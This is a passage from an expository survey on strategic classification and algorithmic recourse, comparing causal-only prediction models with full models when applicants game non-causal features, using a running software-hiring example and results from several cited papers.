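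Góis and colleagues' zero-error result does not require U to be independent of the causal features, because everyone at the upper edge of the ambiguous region is qualified whatever their value of U. But the company has to find that edge from data, and if a hidden cause distorts the data, the company may put the edge in the wrong place.

### False and indirect measurements of causes

Companies use records of causal features, and a record can change when the feature does not. For example, a higher income helps people repay loans, but writing a higher income on the application form does not. If the software company relies on applicants to report their own training, someone with X = −1 can claim X = 0. The model then estimates that they have a 50% chance of being qualified, when their real chance is 16%. If every rejected applicant lies like this, the model accepts everyone and its accuracy is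 50%, no better than the full model after everyone posts code.

The company can catch some of these lies by checking. Genuine records that measure a cause indirectly are harder to deal with. Suppose the company counts training certificates. The count predicts skill because training leads to both, but the certificates themselves don't influence skill. An applicant can collect them from courses that teach nothing, without lying. By the strict definition the count is a non-causal feature, even though the company may well have labelled it "training" and kept it in a model meant to use only causal features.

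Indirect measurement also affects people who respond honestly. If the count equals training plus an independent error of the same variance, the best estimate of skill is half the count, so the model underestimates the effect of real training. Someone with a count of −1 who does one more unit of real training reaches the cutoff, where the model estimates a 50% chance of being qualified, but their real chance is 66%. Someone who instead buys the extra certificate gets the same estimate, but their real chance is still 34%.

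## Finding out which features are causal

A company that wants a causal-only model first has to work out which of its features are causes, and intuition is an unreliable guide. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would. The company's records are also of limited help, because different causal graphs can produce exactly the same records.

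### Graphs that fit the same data

In the running example, training X raises skill Y, and skill raises code activity Z. Suppose an analyst has records of all three for past applicants but doesn't know how they influence each other. These equations fit the records perfectly:

Z = V₁
Y = ⅔Z + V₂
X = ½Y + V₃

The noise terms are independent and normal, with variances 3, ⅔ and ½. In this version, posting code makes people skilled, and being skilled leads them to get training. Every average, variance and covariance is the same as under the true equations. These quantities fully determine the distribution of normal variables with linear relationships, so collecting more records would not help tell the two versions apart. A graph in which skill leads to both training and code activity fits equally well.

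| Graph | Effect on skill of one more unit of training | Effect on skill of one more unit of code activity |
|---|---|---|
| Training → skill → code activity | 1 | 0 |
| Code activity → skill → training | 0 | ⅔ |
| Training ← skill → code activity | 0 | 0 |

Statisticians call such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class. All three graphs imply that training and code activity are unrelated among people with the same skill. The analyst can use the records to rule out a graph in which training and code activity separately cause skill, because the two would then be uncorrelated across all applicants, but they are correlated. The analyst can therefore learn that skill lies between the other two variables, but not which way the arrows point.

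Sometimes other information reveals the causal direction. A degree that someone finished ten years ago cannot be an effect of their skill today. Curved relationships or noise that isn't normally distributed can also make the direction detectable from the data, but a company can't count on having either kind of evidence.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues proved that reliably designing models that encourage improvement requires solving this problem. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns an oracle, a procedure that always gives the right answer. Given the joint distribution of some features and a target, and the cost of changing each feature, the oracle returns a model that raises the target on average, or reports failure if no such model exists. Under the theorem, someone who knows which variables are linked, but not the direction of any link, can find every direction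 by calling the oracle once per link.

The proof works like this:

1. Take a link between two variables, A and B. Make B the target and use all the other variables as features, along with an exact copy of A.
2. Make changes to A free, and set the cost of changing anything else at twice the largest value any variable can take. No score is high enough to justify that cost, so people change only A.
3. Suppose the arrow runs from B to A. Changing A then cannot affect B, even indirectly, because a route from A back to B would create a loop. No model can raise B, so the oracle reports failure.
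4. Suppose the arrow runs from A to B. Some change to A then raises B on average, and a model can bring it about by accepting only people who set A to the right value for them. The copy keeps each person's original value of A, so the model can still work out the right value after they change it. A suitable model therefore exists, and the oracle must return one.
5. The oracle's answer gives the direction of the link. Repeat this for every other link.

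The running example needs two calls to the oracle. If skill is the target and people can change only their code activity, the oracle returns failure, so the arrow runs from skill to code activity. If they can change only their training, the oracle returns a model, so the arrow runs from training to skill.

The theorem assumes that the graph has no loops, that no hidden factor influences two variables, and that the variables have limits, so the normal curves in the running example would have to be cut off somewhere. People must get at least some fixed fraction of the best available payoff, but they need not respond perfectly. The most important assumption is that whenever A causes B, some change to A raises the average of B. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus separate noise. The assumption would fail for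 a course that helps half its students exactly as much as it harms the rest, if nobody could tell in advance which students it would help.

They prove a similar result about the cost functions mentioned earlier, which make an action free unless it raises the target. Anyone who had such a function for the running example could identify the non-causal features by checking which ones are free to both raise and lower. Writing down the cost function therefore requires knowing which features are causal.

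Miller and colleagues caution that these are "not hardness results per se". The theorem shows that good incentives require causal knowledge, but not that this knowledge is harder to get than statisticians already thought. It also concerns a procedure that works for every target and every set of costs, so a company could still find one good model by luck or from common knowledge, such as the fact that people learn from courses. The company can also run experiments, since it controls the rule that people respond to.

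### Testing rules one at a time

Shavit and colleagues point out that publishing a decision rule is itself an intervention, so a company can observe how people respond instead of having to predict it. In their model, a rule scores people on features the company can see. People choose how much effort to put into various activities, each of which may change several features, including hidden ones. The burden of an activity rises with the square of the effort.

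Suppose the software company tries two rules, each giving one point per unit of a single feature. Doing a units of training and posting b units of code takes an applicant effort equivalent to ½a² + ½b² points. As before, each unit of training also raises both skill and code activity by one unit.

| Rule | Change in training | Change in code activity | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards training only | +1 | +1 | +1 |
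| Rewards code activity only | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Rewarding code activity makes people train too, because trained people publish more code and the first units of any activity take little effort in this example. The company's conclusion should depend on its objective. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three objectives: raising people's outcomes, predicting outcomes accurately once people have responded, and estimating the true effect of each feature.

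They show that these can conflict, using the example of a car insurer that cannot see how defensively people drive. Buying a car makes people drive more defensively to protect it, so rewarding car ownership improves outcomes even though ownership itself has no effect on accidents. Driving a minivan, as before, is useful for prediction but makes nobody safer. Having a motorcycle licence makes people one unit safer, but the experience of getting it makes them reckless, and so two units less safe. An insurer that correctly estimated the benefit of the licence and rewarded people for having one would therefore cause more accidents.

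To raise outcomes, the decision-maker first records the average outcome with no published rule. It then tests rules that each reward a single feature, and gives each feature a weight in proportion to how much its rule raised the average. It can test all the rules at once on separate groups, and it doesn't need to know what activities people can choose from. In the table, skill rises equally under both rules, so training and code activity would get equal weight. The company would then have a rule that encourages people to improve, but it wouldn't know which feature is causal.

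Predicting accurately is harder. Part of the error comes from predicting outcomes for people as they were before responding to the model, and the rest comes from misjudging how their responses change those outcomes. Shavit and colleagues can minimise the total error efficiently if the original model overestimates how much people's responses help them, as it does when people game it.

In the method for estimating true effects, a company rewards each feature to see how people's features change, calculates which rule would produce the most informative data, and then runs an ordinary regression. The method works only if the company can see every feature that affects the outcome. The software company cannot use this method because it cannot see talent (U₂), which affects both skill and code activity.

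All three methods make the company's decisions less accurate while the tests are running, and applicants in some of the test groups put effort into features that may be worthless. Shavit and colleagues recommend the methods for outcomes that appear quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, rather than long-term success in a profession.

### Changing rules as instruments

The two rules in the table are enough to identify the causal feature, even though talent is hidden. Let p be the true effect of a unit of training on skill, and q the effect of a unit of code activity. The first rule gives p + q = 1 and the second gives p + 2q = 1, so p = 1 and q = 0.

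*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general method. An instrument is a variable that changes the features, affects the outcome only through them, and is unrelated to people's hidden characteristics. The method uses the published rule as the instrument. The decision-maker records the rule each applicant faced, the features they ended up with and their outcome. One regression estimates how the rule's weights change the features, and another estimates how the weights change the outcome. Combining the two gives the effect of each feature on the outcome.

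They tested the method on simulated university applicants, based on the grades and test scores of 1,000 real students. Applicants came from advantaged or disadvantaged backgrounds, which affected their school records and college grades. In the simulation, high-school grades raised college grades, but scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, had no effect. An ordinary regression nevertheless estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 grade points. The instrumental estimate converged on the true value of zero over 5,000 applicants.

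A university can apply the method to past changes in its admissions rule, but only if the reasons for those changes had nothing to do with the applicants. Otherwise, it can vary the rule's weights at random. Applicants with identical records may then get different scores, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge some people would consider unfair. Smaller variations treat people more equally but require more applicants, and so more time. If the university halves the variance of its weights, it needs about four times as many applicants for the same guaranteed accuracy.

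The method also assumes linear effects and applicants who know the rule and respond rationally. It fails if the rule changes something hidden that affects the outcome. For instance, if a discount for car owners makes them drive more defensively, the method will wrongly attribute the effect of that driving to car ownership. It is therefore better suited to cases where the hidden characteristics are ones people cannot easily change, such as family background.

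### Learning from ordinary refits

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a decision-maker can get evidence about which features are causal without running special tests, just by refitting its model after each batch of people. In the paper's example, a university's records show that both high-school grades and the make of car an applicant's parents drive predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them for the visit day. Cars will then predict success less well, and the next refit will give them less weight. If the university rewards grades, students will study more and do better at university, so grades will keep their weight.

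After people change their features, the university observes the new features and the outcomes, and estimates the features' effects by least squares. It learns only about features that people change. Suppose a unit of one feature raises the outcome by 1 and a unit of another raises it by 2, but the initial model puts more weight on the weaker one. Everyone changes that feature, and the data contain no information about the other's effect. If the university chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, it gives the untested feature a weight of zero, so nobody changes it.

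Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by giving large weights to features that the data do not yet cover, so that people try them. They prove that the estimates then approach the true effects. But people in the early batches may spend their whole budget on a useless feature because of an arbitrary weight, and the scores in those batches can be very inaccurate. The method also requires people to really change their features. If students lied about their grades, the university would find that higher grades did not lead to success.

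The paper has limited relevance to gaming because it assumes that the unrecorded influences on the outcome average zero whatever features a person has. That excludes code activity, which partly reflects the same talent as skill does, and minivans, which reflect defensive driving. In the earlier refit, code activity kept most of its weight even though every rejected applicant had gamed it. The assumption allows non-causal features that only track the causes, as cars might track grades, but an ordinary regression with enough data would already give such a feature no weight unless it tracked the causes perfectly. Repeated refits are therefore most useful for separating features that have always moved together.

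### Advice when the graph is uncertain

A company that cannot run experiments may still narrow the causal graph down to a few possibilities. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for advice that works under every remaining graph. In their example, a mortgage lender cannot tell whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents people from saving. The easiest advice under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

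Sometimes no such action exists. If the software company considered all three graphs in the earlier table possible, it could tell applicants to train and to post code. Doing both would raise skill under two of the graphs, but neither would raise it under the graph where skill causes both.

Li and colleagues also tried requiring advice to work under only some of the possible causal graphs. In simulations with 20 features and 20 possible graphs, requiring advice to work under all 20 graphs produced advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them. Requiring it to work under only 80% of the graphs produced advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184. The weaker requirement let advice fail under up to four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them. All 436 pieces of advice had passed a check against the fitted models, so the check missed the 252 that failed.

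The weaker requirement did better when people had few options. In a simulated loan study where applicants could not directly raise their savings, the strict version found advice for 19 of 1,000 people in the hardest setting. A version that needed only half of the graphs found advice for 202, and more people succeeded. In all these tests, success meant that the model accepted the person, whether or not the target had improved. The method assumes that the true graph is among the candidates and that there are no hidden common causes.

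Even the correct causal graph may not determine what will happen to a particular person. Plečko and colleagues give an example that can be applied to a training course. Scores average 0 without the course and 1 with it, and applicants need a score of 1. The course might simply add one point to everyone's score, or it might also reverse people's positions, so that someone half a point above average without it would be half a point below average with it. An applicant who scored 0.5 without the course would rise to 1.5 in the first case and stay at 0.5 in the second. A randomised trial could not distinguish these cases, because the overall distribution of scores is the same in both, but records of the same people's scores before and after the course could.

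Applicants may be unsure about the graph too. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, assume that people know which features influence each other but not how strongly. In a simple case where the uncertainty about each feature is independent, the effort people put into a feature is proportional to

expected effect on the score / (k₁ + k₂ × variance of that effect),

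where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. People therefore avoid features whose effects they are unsure of. This could encourage gaming. An applicant can see exactly how much posting code adds to the score, but may not know how much more code they would publish after a course.

Efthymiou and colleagues simulated patients whose heart-disease risk score depended only on conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. When patients knew the score's weights, they put most of their effort into diet, exercise and other habits, because these affect several conditions at once. When they were less sure of the weights, they shifted effort towards treating the conditions directly. The simulations varied only what patients knew about the score. They based the strength of each causal link on how strongly experts agreed that it was causal, which is a poor measure of the size of an effect.

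### What a wrong label does

If the software company mistakes code activity for a cause, it keeps the full model, which applicants can still game. Applicants who are bad at gaming also lose out. Harris and colleagues prove that two people with the same causal features, and the same ability to improve them, can get scores that differ by any amount if one is better at changing a non-causal feature.

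A company that gets both arrows backwards would drop training from its model and keep code activity. Testing the model on past applicants would not expose the mistake, because code activity predicts their skill better than training does.

Mistaking a cause for an effect can also prevent applicants from getting an interview by improving a skill in a real way. Suppose that supervised practice, P, adds to skill as much as training does, so that Y = X + P + U₂, and that P is independent of X and U₂. The company believes that practice is only an effect of skill, so it drops P from the model. An applicant with X = −1 and P = 1.5 has a 69% chance of being qualified, but the model rejects them. More practice would make them a better engineer but would not get them an interview. Their only recourse is to train, even if they cannot afford a course.

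Dropping practice from the model by mistake is harder to discover than leaving code activity in. When people game code activity, the company soon meets unqualified engineers who posted a lot of code. When the company drops practice, nobody has a reason to practise more, so it gets no new evidence about whether practice works. To find out, the company would have to reward practice for at least some applicants.

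## What causal-only models cost in accuracy and access to recourse

A company that uses only causal features loses accuracy, even if it has correctly identified every cause. In the running example, an applicant with little training and a lot of published code, at X = −1 and Z = 2, has a 76% chance of being qualified. The causal-only model rejects them because it doesn't use the code. It accepts another applicant, at X = 0.5 and Z = −3, who has more training than average but has published almost nothing and has only a 4% chance of being qualified.

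Before any applicant responds, the full model and the causal-only model disagree about 19.6% of applicants. The full model is right about 71% of those, so accuracy falls from 83.3% to 75% when the causal-only model is used instead. Out of 1,000 applicants, each model rejects 500, but the causal-only model rejects 125 who are already qualified, compared with 83 for the full model.

The loss comes from discarding information. For normal variables, the information that features carry about skill is

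½ log₂(variance of skill before seeing them ÷ variance after).

Observing training reduces the variance from 2 to 1, which gives half a bit of information. Observing both training and code activity reduces it to ½, which gives one bit, so the company loses half the information by dropping code activity.

Restricting the model to causal features lowers accuracy more when the discarded feature is more predictive. If the standard deviation of the noise in code activity were halved, the full model would be right for 89.8% of applicants, and the restriction would lower accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. If it were doubled instead, the full model would be right for 78.2%, and the restriction would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

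Whether the company should pay depends on how many people would game the full model. Suppose a random share p of rejected applicants respond to whichever model the company uses, by posting code under the full model or by training under the causal-only model. In percentage points,

accuracy of the full model = 83.3 − 33.3p
accuracy of the causal-only model = 75 − 12.5p.

The two are equal when p is 40%. If the people who would have posted code do not train, the causal-only model stays at 75% and the break-even point is 25%.

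### Comparisons on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, measured how much accuracy models lose when restricted to causal features. They used 16 prediction tasks, including income, unemployment, diabetes and voting, and tested whether causal features help when a model moves to a new setting, or domain. For example, they trained models to predict income in most of the United States and tested them on New England.

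The researchers used the published literature to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A broader set, "arguably causal", also included features that plausibly affect the target and features that might both affect it and be affected by it. Of the 23 features in the income data, 15 were arguably causal, including the 4 causal ones.

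Models that used all the features were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the original domain and the new one. On 7 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. The all-feature models also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models on 7 tasks when moved to the new domain. The causal models did better on this measure on only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they again predicted the most common outcome.

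Five of the tasks included effects of the target, the same kind of feature as code activity. In the unemployment task, one such feature was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year. Adding these effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on some of the same data. With XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, the average accuracy was:

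| Features used | Original domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

The strict selection lowers accuracy by 4 points in the original domain and 7 in the new one, while the broad selection lowers it by less than half a point in either. So the loss depends heavily on how sure a company wants to be that a feature is a cause. But the broad selection protects less against gaming, since some of its features may be partly or wholly effects of the target.

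Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden causes that differ between domains. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Features that give information about a hidden cause improve predictions even if they have no effect on the target, as promptness in answering emails did in the earlier example about motivation. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for particular hidden causes is thin, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for the list of candidates.

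Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the comparison did not test the theory fairly. A real causal relationship should stay the same across domains if the data include all the causes. But many of the features that Nastl and Hardt labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, had some of the least stable relationships with the target, while many non-causal features had stable ones. Either the labels were wrong or hidden causes distorted the relationships.

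Machlanski and colleagues simulated data to show when causal features help. The causal model did better when the link between the non-causal features and the target reversed in the new domain, and the all-feature model did better when the link stayed the same. This supports the theory but is of little use to a company, because most companies could not choose causal features much better than Nastl and Hardt did by reading research and consulting a doctor about the hospital data. Nastl and Hardt had also accepted that their results contradict only the idea that the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theory itself.

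Using causal knowledge without banning any features may avoid some of the loss. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it combines existing features into new ones. On American census data, the system kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when the researchers moved it to data from another state or from 2014 to 2018. After two of the three moves, a rival method based on correlations did worse than a model using the original features. But a model that gives weight to non-causal features can still be gamed.

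None of these tests involved people responding to a model, such as New England residents changing their working weeks to improve their scores. Nastl and Hardt point out that if domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best model for one is also the best for the others. Gaming is a different kind of change, because it gives unqualified people the same records as qualified ones. It is also concentrated on features that improve a person's score and that people can change easily. The comparisons are therefore good evidence of what a company loses by dropping non-causal features when nobody games them, but little evidence of what it gains when people do.

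### Fewer ways to be accepted

The four causal features in the income data were age, sex, race and place of birth, none of which a rejected person can change. Ustun and colleagues note that a linear model whose features are all fixed gives no recourse to anyone it rejects. Applicants cannot game such a model without lying, but only because they have no honest way to change its decisions.

Other tasks allow slightly more recourse. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. A strict causal-only model of diabetes risk would therefore leave out the things doctors are most likely to advise patients to change.

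Ustun and colleagues measured how dropping features affects recourse, using data on 30,000 credit card customers. They fitted a series of models with an increasingly strong penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. They defined the difficulty of recourse as the largest change a person has to make in any feature, in percentiles of the population. With a weak penalty, everyone had recourse, and the median person had to move 20 percentiles. With a strong penalty, accuracy was almost the same, but some people had no recourse, and the median for the rest was 39 percentiles.

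This penalty removed features for being uninformative, whether or not they were causal, so the effect would differ in size for a causal-only model, but the mechanism would be the same. As the models lost features that people could change, the fixed ones mattered more. Much of the loss of recourse came from a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting against the customer. A company that wants a causal-only model could look for similar substitutes before accepting that some applicants will have no recourse.

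The software company could also measure the loss in advance. Ustun and colleagues propose calculating the cost of recourse twice, first allowing changes only to causal features, then also to features that people can easily manipulate, such as their social media presence. In the first calculation, applicants who cannot take time off or pay for a course would have no recourse. Suppose 40% of applicants are in that position, regardless of their skill. Out of 1,000 applicants, the causal-only model rejects 500 and leaves 200 of them with no recourse. Fifty of those 200 are already qualified. Under the full model, all of them could have published code.

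Many non-causal features are much better evidence of skill than published code that a script can produce. For example, a strict causal-only model would exclude a score on a supervised programming test, because the score is an effect of skill and taking the test does not make anyone a better engineer. But such a score is hard to raise without learning to program, so an employer that discarded it would prevent little gaming. It would also lose what may be the only convincing evidence a self-taught applicant can offer.

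### Effort by people who are already qualified

The idea of social burden, which Jagadeesan and colleagues used, comes from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). Formally,

social burden = E[cost of the cheapest change that gets accepted | qualified].

Milli and colleagues assume that people's responses do not affect whether they are qualified, and that records with a higher probability of being qualified are always harder to reach. Under these assumptions, every decision rule amounts to a minimum probability of being qualified. A company that ignores gaming sets this threshold at 50%. One that expects gaming can improve its accuracy by raising the threshold, up to a point. Milli and colleagues prove that every such gain in accuracy also raises the social burden. They recommend a threshold between 50% and the most accurate one, depending on what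 is at stake for each side.

The theorem does not cover a company that drops features. Its assumption about costs implies that, for any given applicant, the records X = −1, Z = 1 and X = 0, Z = 0 cost the same to reach, because people with either record have a 50% chance of being qualified. But the first may be far cheaper, which is the problem with using code activity. The definition of social burden still applies. If a unit of training costs 1, the social burden of the causal-only model is 0.117. Under the full model, it is 0.065 if applicants train, or 0.033 if they post code at a quarter of the cost of training.

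The restriction therefore raises the burden on qualified people by nearly 80%, even if nobody would have gamed the full model, because the causal-only model identifies qualified people less accurately. If every rejected applicant trains, qualified people do 15% of the training under the causal-only model, compared with 7% under the full model. This outweighs the drop in average training per applicant from 0.49 units to 0.40.

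Error rates can leave out the effort that a strict rule demands of people who were already qualified. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, study strict rules in settings where people respond by really improving, such as a school that admits students above a certain test score. They point out that their measure of error does not count this effort. The same is true of the example in which Góis and colleagues eliminate errors with a high cutoff on a causal feature. The rule eventually accepts the qualified people it first rejected, but only after they raise the feature by up to 0.5.

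The full model can also waste qualified people's effort. Milli and colleagues observe that creditworthy Americans routinely open extra credit lines just to improve their scores. A causal-only lender would spare them this effort. People who work on a real cause at least benefit from it, as when an engineer takes an unnecessary course but becomes a better engineer.

### Unequal costs between groups

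If training costs some people more than others, the decisions of a model that uses only training will reflect that inequality. Suppose two groups start with the same distribution of training and skill, and an interview is worth 1 to everyone. A unit of training costs 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, perhaps because the second group lives far from any college. People in the first group will do up to one unit of training to be accepted, and people in the second up to half a unit.

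| | Training costs 1 | Training costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the causal-only model after responding | 84% | 69% |
| Already qualified but still rejected | 1.3% | 4.8% |

If both groups could post code at a cost of 0.25 per unit, the full model would accept 95% of each, but many more of the people it accepted would be unqualified.

Milli and colleagues found the same tendency in their setting. They show that the social burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap between groups grows as the institution makes its rule more accurate when people game it.

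Differences in how hard recourse is for each group can also be a reason to choose a causal-only model. If the better-off group has more of the time and knowledge that gaming requires, keeping code activity in the model widens the gap. The company has to compare the inequality under each model, even if it removes sensitive features. Ustun and colleagues fitted a model to German credit data without using gender and found that recourse could still be harder for one sex than the other, even among people with similar predicted risk and the same actual outcome.

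### When applicants gain

Acceptance can harm an unqualified applicant, such as a borrower who defaults or a student who fails the course. Góis and colleagues build this into their account of what applicants want. In their model, a person's utility is

δ if accepted − cost of the changes they made − δ₂ if accepted but unqualified.

They compare two institutions. One uses the rule that would be most accurate if nobody changed their features. The other anticipates how people will change their features and uses the rule that is most accurate after they do. They prove, under fairly general assumptions, that if a false acceptance does no harm (δ₂ = 0), applicants are worse off on average with the second institution because it accepts fewer records.

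If δ₂ is large enough, applicants gain. The condition is

δ₂ > (extra cost of changes + δ × share who lose their acceptance) / share who are no longer accepted while unqualified.

The numerator is everything applicants lose from the stricter rule. The denominator is the number of people the rule saves from a harmful acceptance, either by rejecting them or by leading them to improve instead of gaming. Góis and colleagues give an example in which applicants gain even though a false acceptance harms them less than being accepted benefits them.

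Their result compares an institution that anticipates responses with one that does not. The better rule uses only causal features under the conditions of their zero-error theorem, but it may use others elsewhere. The same accounting can be applied directly to the software company, though. Suppose every rejected applicant responds, and that posting code costs a quarter as much as training. Both models end up accepting everyone, so nobody loses their acceptance. The share of applicants who are accepted but unqualified falls from 50% under the full model to 37.5% under the causal-only model. The average cost of responding rises from 0.244 to 0.399. Applicants therefore gain on average if

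δ₂ > (0.399 − 0.244) / 0.125 = 1.24,

that is, if being hired for a job they cannot do is worse for them than doing about one and a quarter units of training. If posting code costs nothing, the figure is 3.2.

Some applicants are worse off under the causal-only model, which the average doesn't show. The applicant at X = −1 and Z = 2 gets an interview under the full model without doing anything. Under the causal-only model, they must first do a unit of training, which raises their chance of being qualified from 76% to 98%. Switching models is worthwhile for them only if δ₂ is more than 4.5. A qualified applicant who cannot train loses the interview and gets nothing in return, however large δ₂ is.

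The size of δ₂ also varies between uses. It is probably large for mortgages, where a borrower who defaults can lose their home. It is close to zero for the careless driver who buys a minivan, because they aren't harmed by paying a lower premium than their risk justifies. In the Covid example, most of the harm from admitting an infected visitor falls on patients. The insurer and the hospital may well be right to use a stricter rule, but they could not justify it as for the applicant's own good.

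## Keeping the full model and advising only on causes

A company can avoid these losses by keeping code activity in its model but never advising anyone to post code. König and colleagues proposed this in 2021.

In the running example, the company would still reject people whose prediction (X + Z)/2 is below zero, but it would tell them only how much training they need. Someone with a prediction of −1 needs one unit. If every rejected applicant follows this advice and nobody games the model, the qualified share rises from 50% to 66.7%, with an average of 0.98 units of training per rejected person. Under the causal-only model, the share rises to 62.5%, with an average of 0.80 units. The full model identifies the people who need training more accurately, so each additional qualified applicant takes 2.9 units of training, compared with 3.2 under the causal-only model.

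### Adding the target to the recourse problem

The 2021 paper has two versions of the idea. Meaningful recourse adds a second constraint to causal recourse:

minimise cost(a; x) over feasible a, subject to f(xₐ) ≥ t and yₐ ≥ t.

Here f(xₐ) is the model's prediction after the action, yₐ is the target after the action, and t is the threshold. To calculate yₐ, the software company must know the whole structural causal model, including the equation for the target. It must also work out a person's exact noise terms from their features, which is possible only if the features determine the target perfectly. The company cannot do this, because two people with the same training and code activity can differ in skill.

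Effective recourse is less demanding. It keeps only the constraint on the prediction and limits actions to causes of the target. This doesn't rule out any meaningful recommendation, since acting on anything else leaves the target unchanged. The company still has to know how its features affect one another, but it doesn't need the equation for the target. The advice in the running example is effective in this sense, but it takes people just to the model's threshold, so only half of those who follow it are qualified.

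König and colleagues also point out that improvement may not be enough when places are limited. If the company can interview only 500 of its 1,000 applicants, it will have to raise its threshold after more of them have trained.

### Requiring improvement instead of acceptance

In their later paper, König and colleagues removed the prediction from the problem. Improvement-focused recourse is the solution to

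minimise cost(a; x) over feasible a, subject to γ(a) ≥ γ̄,

where γ(a) is the probability that the person will be qualified after the action and γ̄ is a level chosen in advance, such as 90%. They considered requiring acceptance as well. If improvement already leads to acceptance, the extra constraint is redundant. If it does not, the constraint would deny people a possibly cheaper way to become qualified just because the model fails to recognise it. They prefer to change how the company evaluates people who reapply.

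The individual version uses everything in the person's record:

γ(a) = P(qualified after a | all current features, do(a)).

For the calculation, the company first infers the person's noise terms from their features. It does not know whether the person is already qualified, so it considers both possibilities and weights them by the model's estimate. It then applies the action and recomputes the other variables with the same noise. This requires the full structural causal model, but the features no longer have to determine the target perfectly.

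For the applicant at X = −1 and Z = −1, the unobserved talent U₂ has mean 0 and variance 1/2. After *a* units of training, their chance of being qualified is Φ(√2(*a* − 1)), where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. One unit gives them an even chance, and a 90% chance takes 1.9 units. If all rejected applicants trained until they had a 90% chance of being qualified, they would do 1.88 units on average, and 86.7% of all applicants would be qualified. But the model would accept each of them well before they finished, so anyone who knew the threshold could stop training with only an even chance of being qualified.

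The subpopulation version needs only the causal graph and ordinary data, provided that no hidden factor influences two of the variables. It uses only the features that the action cannot affect:

γ(a) = P(qualified after a | features unaffected by a, do(a)).

If the hospital in the Covid example also recorded postcodes, this version would estimate the effect of vaccination for everyone in the visitor's postcode. It would ignore the visitor's own symptoms, because vaccination affects them.

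In the running example, training affects code activity, so the subpopulation version cannot use either feature of the applicant's record. To give an even chance of being qualified, it recommends that everyone with below-average training reach X = 0, which is also the causal-only model's cutoff. This is poor advice for an applicant at X = −1 and Z = −3, whose low code activity suggests little talent. After the recommended unit of training, they have only an 8% chance of being qualified, and the full model still rejects them. An applicant at X = −1 and Z = 0 gets the same advice but needs only half as much training.

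### From improvement to acceptance

An applicant who has become qualified still needs the company to recognise that they are. König and colleagues show that, under the subpopulation version's assumptions, the most accurate ordinary model remains correct on average for people who act on causes, as long as their new records resemble those in the old data. The average score of people who follow the advice then equals γ, their probability of being qualified.

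This gives a lower limit on the share who are accepted, η. Accepted people have scores of at most 1, and rejected people have scores of at most the threshold t. The average therefore cannot exceed η + (1 − η)t, which means that

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With a threshold of 50%, advice that gives people a 95% chance of being qualified (γ = 95%) gives them at least a 90% chance of acceptance. The guaranteed chance of acceptance falls to 50% at γ = 75% and to zero at γ = 50%, although in the running example everyone who follows the individual advice is accepted.

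An ordinary model can miss improvements that the individual version predicts correctly. In an example from the same paper, a first feature influences the target, which influences a second feature. Each step adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second feature is capped at 2. If someone has features 0 and 2, both steps must have added 1, so raising their first feature to 1 is certain to make their target 2. But their new record of 1 and 2 could also belong to someone whose target is 1, so an ordinary model gives a target of 2 a probability of only two thirds. (The paper gives one half, which overlooks the cap.) König and colleagues therefore suggest that the company keep the old record and use it, along with the action and the new record, when the person reapplies.

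### Results in simulations

König and colleagues compared the methods in four simulated settings, with ten runs of 200 people each. Everyone followed the advice, which came from the correct causal model. The table shows the share of people who were qualified afterwards and the average cost. Causal recourse aimed for a 90% chance of acceptance, and the other two methods aimed for a 90% chance of improvement.

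| Setting | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused, individual | Improvement-focused, subpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | 47%, cost 2.36 | 90%, cost 3.70 | 89%, cost 3.87 |
| Two causes and one effect | 24%, cost 2.24 | 91%, cost 3.00 | 89%, cost 2.86 |
| Programming skill | 0%, cost 0.10 | 96%, cost 10.38 | 96%, cost 10.46 |
| Covid screening | 0%, cost 0.55 | 89%, cost 1.61 | 81%, cost 1.42 |

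For programmers, improvement cost about a hundred times as much as gaming, largely because the simulation assigned a much higher cost to experience than to code submissions. In the setting with two causes and one effect, where all features had the same cost per unit, improvement could cost little. Advice aiming at a 75% chance of improvement cost 2.16 and left 77% of people qualified, while causal recourse aiming at a 75% chance of acceptance cost 2.28 and left 25% qualified.

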